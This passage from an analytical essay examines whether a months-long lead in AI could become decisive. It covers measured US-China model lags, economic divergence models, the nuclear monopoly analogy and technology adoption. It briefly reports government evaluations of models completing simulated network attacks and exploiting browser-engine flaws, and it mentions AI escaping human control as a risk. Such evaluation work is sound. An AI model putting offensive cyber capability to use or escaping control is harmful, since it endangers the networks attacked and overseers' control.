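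### What could lengthen a lead

A laboratory can stop publishing, keep its best models closed and vet its staff. It can also earn money by selling access to a closed model without releasing the technology, which seems to answer Christiano's objection, but paying customers may be distilling the model. To prevent that completely, the laboratory would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue, some of which would have paid for the next model.

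Chip controls restrict the one input that a follower can't copy. Chinese companies responded by concentrating on open models built on what DW (2026) calls "good enough" technology. Reuters adds that distillation could make the controls less effective, since a developer needs fewer chips to reach capabilities it borrows from a rival. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the site Kritik Bakis, argues that the controls become nearly useless if China develops its own supply of advanced chips, but that they still buy time, though weakened, if China catches up through theft and distillation.

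AI that does AI research could lengthen a lead. Human researchers spread ideas when they give talks, change jobs and gossip, but automated researchers and their discoveries could stay inside one company, so most of the acceleration would benefit only that company. However, the entire research staff would be stored in one set of files, and a single theft could give a rival all of it. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived for similar reasons. A leader relying on automated research would have to protect its model weights better than the Manhattan Project protected the atomic bomb from Soviet spies.

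### The lag in 2026

To measure a lag in months, analysts usually score many models on the same tests and find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Using its own index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. A RAND commentary of May 2025, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, had predicted that China would probably catch up that year.

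Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The strongest open models in its data are Chinese, so this is close to a national comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, putting the model eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, according to Digital Today. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

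Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, compared with 30 for Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8. K3 looked like a strong model of the previous generation that led the current one in a few areas.

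Some reports of a vanishing gap measure it in test scores rather than time. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap "has effectively closed", because the best American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026. A difference in scores doesn't show how long a follower would need to catch up. When a test is nearly saturated, a follower might take a long time to gain a few percentage points.

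The lag may have been growing again by late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is a journalist's projection rather than a test result. CAISI and others compare released models, so a laboratory with a much better unreleased model would be further ahead than these figures suggest.

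The leading American laboratories are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model scoring about 156 within eight weeks, between 19 February and 16 April 2026, and their scores differed by less than the margin of error. A company seeking a decisive advantage for itself would therefore have far less time before rivals caught up than the United States would.

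Applying the rule to these lags gives the speed of research at which each would become decisive by Aschenbrenner's standard.

| Lag | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap | Speed-up needed for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (between leading US laboratories) | 120 times | 180 times |
| 4 months | 60 times | 90 times |
| 7 months | 34 times | 51 times |
| 9 months | 27 times | 40 times |
| 14 months | 17 times | 26 times |

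A 34-fold speed-up is not absurd if AI eventually does nearly all research. But the lead would have to stay at seven months as research sped up, and Kokotajlo's correction suggests it would shrink unless the leader kept most of the new ideas to itself. Weapons research would also have to speed up as much as AI research, which is harder because weapons research involves physical tests.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, object to relying on the measured lag at all. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those it derives from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff. The lag combines the two. They would rather know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that mostly copies would slow down with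 them, while one with strong research of its own would keep going and overtake. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to stop. If they are right about that, America could gain several months by protecting its models better, without training anything faster.

### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Hacking is a useful test of how long a lead lasts, because it is a military capability and a laboratory can measure it directly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

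Three months later, AISI and CAISI gave the same exercise to Kimi K3, which completed it in one of ten attempts (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then. Measured by first success, a Chinese model trailed the leading American model by about three months.

The lead was longer when measured by reliability. The two best models in the comparison completed the exercise in six and seven of ten attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. AISI and CAISI also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not achieve it in any. An attacker hoping to disable an enemy's forces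 in a single strike would need the kind of reliability that K3 lacked.

The leading models had advanced further by the time K3 was finished. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network was well protected but had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. So a rival can match one milestone in three months and still be behind on the newest. But three months was too short for Anthropic to gain a lasting advantage from its lead. It spent the time letting selected organisations use its model to secure their own software.

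### The American nuclear monopoly

America's nuclear monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It would have lasted longer without Soviet spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. But the Soviet Union still needed years to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A stolen AI model would be easier to use, because China already has many chips to run it on.

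The United States kept a practical advantage after its atomic monopoly ended, because the Soviet Union needed time to build bombers that could reach America. According to Pimpale, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had both usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both governments knew that this advantage would end. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war while it lasted, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise.

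One reason America did not attack the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme was the number of people who would have died. Pimpale quotes Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, as objecting that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". America also had rather few bombs in the first few years, while the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. Even a successful attack would not have ended the Soviet programme for good unless someone had occupied the country or inspected it indefinitely.

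The United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons and did not gain control of the world, though it is hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or only the will. A government with a six-month lead in superintelligence would have an eighth of that time to turn the technology into usable weapons, decide whether to use them, and win.

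## When an economic lead grows instead of shrinking

A country whose lead in AI lasts only a few months might still gain something permanent from it, if it grows richer during those months and spends the money on extending its lead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asked whether AI would bring a second Great Divergence, the first being when the industrialising countries pulled away from everyone else. The Council collected forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP, mostly over about ten years, and they range from about 1% to 45%. If one country gained the full 45% and its rival gained nothing, the rival would be much poorer by comparison, but it could still compete.

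Those forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. If AI could do every human task, the economy might grow by 45% a year, according to a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson that the Council cites. A country that started growing at that rate five years before its rival would multiply its output more than sixfold in those five years. Sytsma's RAND report, which introduced the idea of a decisive economic advantage, examines whether the rival would then catch up or fall further behind.

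### Two blocs and four gaps

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good using capital, human labour and AI that can do any job a human can. He tracks four gaps between them: in the quality of their technology ($\Delta x$), in how widely they deploy AI in their economies ($\Delta z$), in the hardware available to run it ($\Delta h$), and in other capital ($\Delta\kappa$). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader-to-follower ratio, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

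The income gap $\Delta y$ combines three of them:

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, the capital gap jumps to match the other two, and the income gap is $\Delta x + \Delta z$. If they respond slowly, the capital gap moves toward the income gap at the rate capital wears out, 7% to 12% a year.

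Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps (a dot over a gap means its rate of change):

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
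|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast the technology gap grows (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
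| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The technology equation takes a minimum because a bloc learns only from AI that it actually runs. If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, the equation uses the hardware gap instead, and the last term of the deployment equation reduces the leader's planned deployment towards what its data centres can handle.

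### When a lead fades

Suppose the head start has ended, so $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ are zero, and neither bloc is short of hardware. The technology and deployment gaps then depend only on each other. If both grow at the same steady rate $r$ (or shrink, if $r$ is negative), then

$$r\,\Delta x = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\Delta z = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

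Eliminating the two gaps leaves a quadratic equation:

$$r^2 - (\lambda_x + \lambda_z)\,r + (\lambda_x\lambda_z - \beta\rho) = 0$$

Its two solutions add up to $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ and multiply to $\lambda_x\lambda_z - \beta\rho$. Every lead fades only if both solutions are negative, and that requires a negative sum and a positive product:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

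For an economic lead to shrink, the gaps must tend to close when left alone, at least on balance. They must also close faster than technology and deployment can reopen them by reinforcing each other.

Suppose $\lambda_x = -0.14$, which means that half the technology gap would close in five years if nothing else affected it, and $\lambda_z = -0.2$. Their product is 0.028, so the lead fades if $\beta\rho$ is below 0.028 and grows if it is above.

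| $\beta$ and $\rho$ (each) | $\beta\rho$ | What happens to the lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Halves about every 11 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | Doubles about every 21 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Doubles about every 2 years |

The lead in the table is a logarithm, so doubling it turns a bloc 1.5 times as rich as its rival into one 2.25 times as rich. At $\beta = \rho = 0.2$, that takes about two decades. A hundredfold gap would take roughly 75 years at those values, and about seven years at $\beta = \rho = 0.5$. Sytsma classes both cases as divergence, yet his verbal definition requires that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter, and a follower with 75 years has plenty of time.

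In the simulations, the leader starts ahead or level in everything, but real rivals may each lead in different areas. In the $\beta = \rho = 0.2$ case, a country with 30% better technology but half its rival's deployment would end up as the follower, because the deployment gap outweighs its technology lead. Sytsma thinks China's capacity to deploy AI and build infrastructure could give it an advantage even without the best models.

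### Self-improvement, deployment and hardware

If AI is good enough at AI research, the technology gap can widen by itself. The model represents this with a positive $\lambda_x$, which is its closest equivalent to an intelligence explosion. Since $\lambda_z$ is negative and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are never below zero, a positive $\lambda_x$ always violates the second condition, so the lead grows however weak the other feedbacks are.

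Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close AI has come to this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power, measuring progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and historically algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. For progress to accelerate in this way, each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising.

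Crossing 15% would not be enough to make $\lambda_x$ positive, because the follower might cross it soon afterwards and might also obtain many of the leader's discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could become superb at improving algorithms, which are easy to test, while improving more slowly at other work in the economy. The leader would then have a runaway lead in AI research but a much smaller lead in income.

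Sytsma's deployment flywheel can run without self-improving AI. A bloc that uses AI in more of its factories and offices collects more experience, which improves its AI and makes it worth using more widely. This is the case where $\beta\rho$ exceeds $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ although both $\lambda$s are negative, as in the lower two rows of the table above.

The flywheel uses a lot of hardware. Suppose that in the $\beta = \rho = 0.2$ example the hardware gap fades at 0.2 a year and $\mu$ is 0.05. The hardware gap then settles at less than half the deployment gap, so the leader runs short of data centres, and from that point on its lead depends on how fast it can build more. With rapid investment, the lead now grows only if

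$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

In the example the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.021, so the shortage turns a growing lead into a shrinking one. If $\mu$ were 0.1, the figures would be 0.02 and 0.014, and the lead would grow again. This is the hardware route, in which the leader earns more, builds more data centres, learns more from running more AI, and so earns still more, while the poorer follower cannot afford to match it. Sytsma's range for $\mu$ corresponds to spending an extra 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and he compares the top of that range to wartime mobilisation.

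Cunningham and colleagues describe similar loops and point out that these loops already operate inside companies, since better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and data. They expect the loops that run through a whole economy to be slower.

Slow investment cannot stop a lead from growing if technology and deployment are already reinforcing each other. The lead only takes longer to show up in national income, which gives the follower somewhat more time to respond.

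### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. He drew each parameter independently, with every value in its range equally likely. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each run covered 20 years, and half the runs assumed rapid investment while the other half assumed slow investment.

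About a fifth of the runs converged, regardless of how long the head start was. Just over half ended with the leader at least a hundred times richer than the follower.

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, rapid investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

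If the two economies started the same size, a hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader's grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

Making the head start eight times longer raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap by only 16 to 20 percentage points and barely changed the share that converged. For a government considering a race, whether leads grow at all would matter more than the length of its head start.

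In more than a quarter of the runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. The leaders in this group were on average only about 30% richer than the followers. Sytsma counts them as having a decisive economic advantage because the gap would eventually become enormous. But the gap in income per person between the United States and its European allies is already wider than 30%, and those allies manage despite it.

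Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80. The deployment flywheel alone drove only two, mostly because growing deployment tends to run into a hardware shortage first. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Sytsma reports that some runs with self-improving AI took as little as three years.

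### What a follower can do about it

Sytsma also reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", makes it harder for the leader to sell its AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and procurement rules.

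Denial worked well when AI was not improving itself. The weak version prevented a hundredfold gap in 30% of these runs, the medium version in 68% and the strong version in 93%. With self-improving AI, even strong denial succeeded in only 12% of runs, and when it failed, it gave the follower about 16 more months. Containment prevented between 10% and 19% of hundredfold gaps without self-improvement and fewer than 1% with it.

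Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time when the follower started early enough. The other runs support acting early less strongly, because strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, while weak denial failed most of the time.

The failure of denial against self-improving AI also follows from how the policy is set up. The strong version lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, so if $\lambda_x$ starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader's automated research, by sabotage or by agreement, would do far more, but the simulations don't include one. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out denial. The United States now restricts China's access to chips, but here a China that had fallen to a fifth of America's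 income would have to restrict America's access.

### How much the assumptions decide

Five-eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ lies above zero, and every run with a positive $\lambda_x$ diverges, so the choice of range meant that about 62% of the runs would diverge. If the range had ended at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the figure would have been 25%. The shares are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts, but a reader who sees "between 40% and 60%" in a summary could easily mistake them for odds.

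Splitting the runs by the sign of $\lambda_x$ is more informative. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and nearly four in five of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 that should have had a negative $\lambda_x$, about one in twenty reached that gap, even though Sytsma let $\beta$ and $\rho$ go as high as 1 with no historical evidence for either. This supports a narrower conclusion than the headline, that extreme economic dominance within 20 years nearly always requires AI that improves itself faster than the improvements leak out.

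The upper limit of 0.5 is also derived from a constant speed advantage, which doesn't fit the role of $\lambda_x$ in the equation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader alone, adding three times the current rate, that half of the extra progress matters to the economy, and that a quarter of that does not reach the follower. The product is $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$, which he rounds down. A constant speed advantage adds the same amount to the gap every year, whereas $\lambda_x$ multiplies the gap, so a larger gap grows faster. With a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5, a leader with twice the follower's technology would have four times as much after about 17 months, 16 times after less than three years and 256 times after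 just over four. A speed advantage belongs more naturally in $\phi$, the head-start term, where it would make the gap grow much more slowly.

Nothing in the equations stops this growth, because the follower's ability to catch up doesn't improve as it falls further behind. In practice it might, since a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a note that this would make divergence less common and turn an endless divergence into "a very large, but finite gap". The size of that gap depends on how strong the effect is. For example, if we ignore deployment and $\lambda_x$ starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the technology gap, the gap stops growing at 2, when the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. That difference is big, but a follower could live with it more easily than with a hundredfold one.

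The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, which removes people as a bottleneck. An appendix relaxes this assumption and shows that divergence remains possible, because the human contribution matters less as AI spreads. This result holds only if AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If some essential work still needed humans, they would become the bottleneck, and each additional AI system would add less than the one before. The appendix doesn't work through this case, which is the one sceptics of explosive growth usually have in mind.

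Capital flows between the blocs, but they do not otherwise trade. A single number for each gap represents everything a follower learns by buying the leader's products, hosting its factories or hiring its staff. There are no third countries to sell to or ally with.

Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI does what its operators want, which he lists as a limitation. The assumption matters a great deal to the argument for racing because a leader that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it. The simulations can't be used to decide how much of that risk to accept.

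### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If it could, its rivals might have no obvious moment at which to resist. Davidson calls the essay speculative and draws its conclusions tentatively.

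Economies have mostly grown exponentially. If America's economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks AI and robots would change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so that growth itself speeds up. His graphs use the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

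where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. He admits that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth by much.

Faster growth can turn a modest economic lead into a very large one. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and Davidson calculates that the leader's economy would be 128 times larger. The argument requires growth to become that fast. He thinks it could, since he sees no reason in principle why factories and computers couldn't double within weeks.

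### Trade and coalitions

The formula treats each country as a closed economy. If the followers trade with one another, the formula should use their combined size. America produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of everyone else would start three times as large and grow faster. Davidson therefore concludes that a country, or a group of allies, needs more than half of world output for its lead to grow.

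He thinks an AI lead could give America more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America about 72% of the total. With the same relative growth, China would go from a fifth to two thirds. The comparison is generous, because a small economy has far more room to expand than one that already makes up a quarter of the world's output. Britain must have started with at most an eighth, since its share grew eightfold. America and its allies together already produce more than half, so they don't need AI for this step.

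Even a very large country depends on others for essential goods. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and America would struggle to replace them quickly. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If output were doubling every year, the leader would regain its earlier output in about 19 months, and he thinks it might accept that temporary loss or threaten to end trade to get better terms. He considers a gradual separation more likely. In his example, every country loses the same proportion of its output, but the side that lost access to ASML's machines would presumably lose more.

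Members of a coalition that could outgrow everyone else might also worry about being left behind later. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the coalition in the first place. Davidson isn't very worried about this because a shared ideology could hold a group of democracies together, and a single government can stop its own regions from breaking away. He may be underestimating the problem for allies, whose companies compete with one another and whose governments change.

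### Copying and the location of the factories

Davidson finds copying by other countries the most convincing objection. Followers grow quickly because they can adopt what the leader had to invent, and to prevent this, the leader would have to stop its own companies from making a lot of money. An American company with superhuman AI would have more cognitive labour than it could use at home, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. Competing American companies would sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, which would build the new robots in Germany. Each generation of robots would then build the next one there. Davidson adds in the discussion under the LessWrong copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that the German government could tax the proceeds.

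He thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home, which would make it poorer in the short run. He sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the economy, or America and its allies could extend today's chip controls to keep AGI away from authoritarian states. The coalition seems much more likely. If it's the realistic route, the lead would go to an alliance that can stay together, and reaching superintelligence a few months sooner may matter less than keeping the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

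Kokotajlo disagreed in the same discussion, applying his 2019 point about leaks and spying to the copying of products. He argued that if the leader's research ran 100 times faster than normal, a product would be obsolete before foreign engineers had worked out how to make it. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing. That's true only if the followers have comparable AI, and Kokotajlo was imagining a follower six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that such a follower might well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to slow down eventually, and the follower would then get AI about as good as the leader's before most of the new factories were built.

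He also doubted that established companies would let an AI developer take all the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and sell to the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent competitor could buy ASML, hire away its staff or steal its data, though stealing data would go beyond peaceful growth.

### Space and the speed of construction

Davidson expects a leading country's growth on Earth to stop once it reaches the limits of technology, which would let other countries catch up. To keep its lead, it would need resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output would get more than 60% of these resources, since its rivals would also recognize their importance and compete for them.

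Much therefore depends on how fast a leader could build factories, machines and other physical capital. Davidson estimated that this capital would double about once a year after AGI, though he has since come to think it might grow faster if an intelligence explosion in software came first. In the discussion, he agreed with Kokotajlo that a country could outgrow everyone else if it gained more than half of the world's useful capital within six months of the end of the software explosion.

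Suppose America starts with a quarter of that capital and the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. America would have to double its capital about every four months to pass half of the total in six months. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about a third of the total after six months and would need around 19 months to reach half. By then, if Davidson is right about how software progress ends, its rivals would have had AI of similar quality for more than a year.

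## How AI capability becomes economic and military power

A country could lead the world in AI for years and still gain little from it, because AI makes a country richer only when its companies use it, and stronger only when its armed forces do. Several scholars of technology think adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. If they are right, a lead of six or nine months in superintelligence is worth much less than it sounds, because a rival could build its own superintelligence before the leader had made much use of the technology.

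### Germany's dyes and America's machine tools

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses historical cases to argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, help explain why one great power overtakes another. These technologies have uses in nearly every industry but take decades to reach them all, so the country that spreads them most widely pulls ahead, whoever invented them. Ding thinks this explains more than the common account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts.

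Ding's account of the late nineteenth century shows how the two explanations differ. William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but by 1913 German companies made most of the world's dyes. Germany also had many of the best research universities. Yet the United States became the leading economy, so dominating a new science-based industry was not enough. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that any part fitted any product of the same model. American gunmakers used them early, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, who agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so methods could spread easily between factories.

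America also had a huge home market and plenty of coal, iron and oil, so we can't tell from this case how much of its rise came from adoption. Ding is also explaining which country grows faster over several decades, much longer than a race to superintelligence would probably last.

### Electricity in war

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the same idea to armed forces, using electricity as its example. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. Factories gained much more once their owners gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout.

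Armed forces were about as slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, which is based on Hertz's discoveries, became important only in the Second World War.

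Almost nobody foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Popular writers in the 1890s expected electric rays of destruction, but the main military gains came in communications. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Aschenbrenner's list of weapons that superintelligence might produce could be wrong in the same way, though superintelligence might still produce others.

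Electricity affected military power partly through industry. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect armed forces to gain most from a general-purpose technology when their country has a strong civilian industry in it. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, but its electrical industry was so small that its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

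Submarines spread much faster than electricity. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. A submarine is a single weapon, so a navy can buy it without reorganising everything else it does. This seems to me the main problem with using electricity as a guide to superintelligence. Superintelligence would be general, but a weapon it designed could be as narrow as a submarine. If one or two such weapons were enough to defeat a rival, a state wouldn't have to transform its whole army.

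### What armed forces need in order to change

Even a single weapon can be hard to adopt. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up an innovation and others don't. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, armed forces need the money to buy or build the innovation and the organisational capacity to change how they recruit, train and fight. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some terrorist groups never took it up because it didn't fit the way they were organised.

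Horowitz used an organisation's age as one measure of its flexibility, since older organisations tend to find change harder. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size is a better measure for terrorist groups. The American armed forces are both old and very large, so they would rate poorly for flexibility on either measure.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, for their OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), that a feast is no help to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

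### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will be adopted slowly. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. A breakthrough speeds up the research much more than the later stages.

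AI capability may not become economic power, partly because performance in a test often doesn't carry over to real work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. People may also try a product long before they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

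They also doubt that superintelligence, as racing advocates conceive it, is a coherent prospect. Someone can reject this doubt and still accept that hospitals, regulators and armies will want evidence from use before they trust a new system, and that evidence takes time to collect no matter how clever the system is.

### Five ways AGI could change a state's power

Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and asks what it would do to the balance between America and China, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He identifies five mechanisms:

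1. faster economic growth and more productive capacity;
2. greater influence over what people around the world read and hear;
3. new weapons and other military uses;
4. AI systems that pursue the wrong goals on a large scale or escape human control;
5. political effects that follow from all this.

Growth, influence over information and new weapons would normally strengthen the state that had AGI. Losing control of the AGI would weaken that state, possibly before its rival suffered at all. The political effects might strengthen or weaken it. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society because he worries that AGI could damage social cohesion at home and abroad.

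Stokes does not think AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to find valuable tasks that its AGI could perform at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. An AGI that routed supply convoys slightly better than existing software, for example, might not be worth the computing power. The objection is weaker against superintelligence, though even that could be too expensive for most tasks.

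China's government seems to be counting on AI adoption. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. His colleague Ruby Scanlon, quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), says the government has pushed a "diffusion agenda".

### From a design to a fielded force

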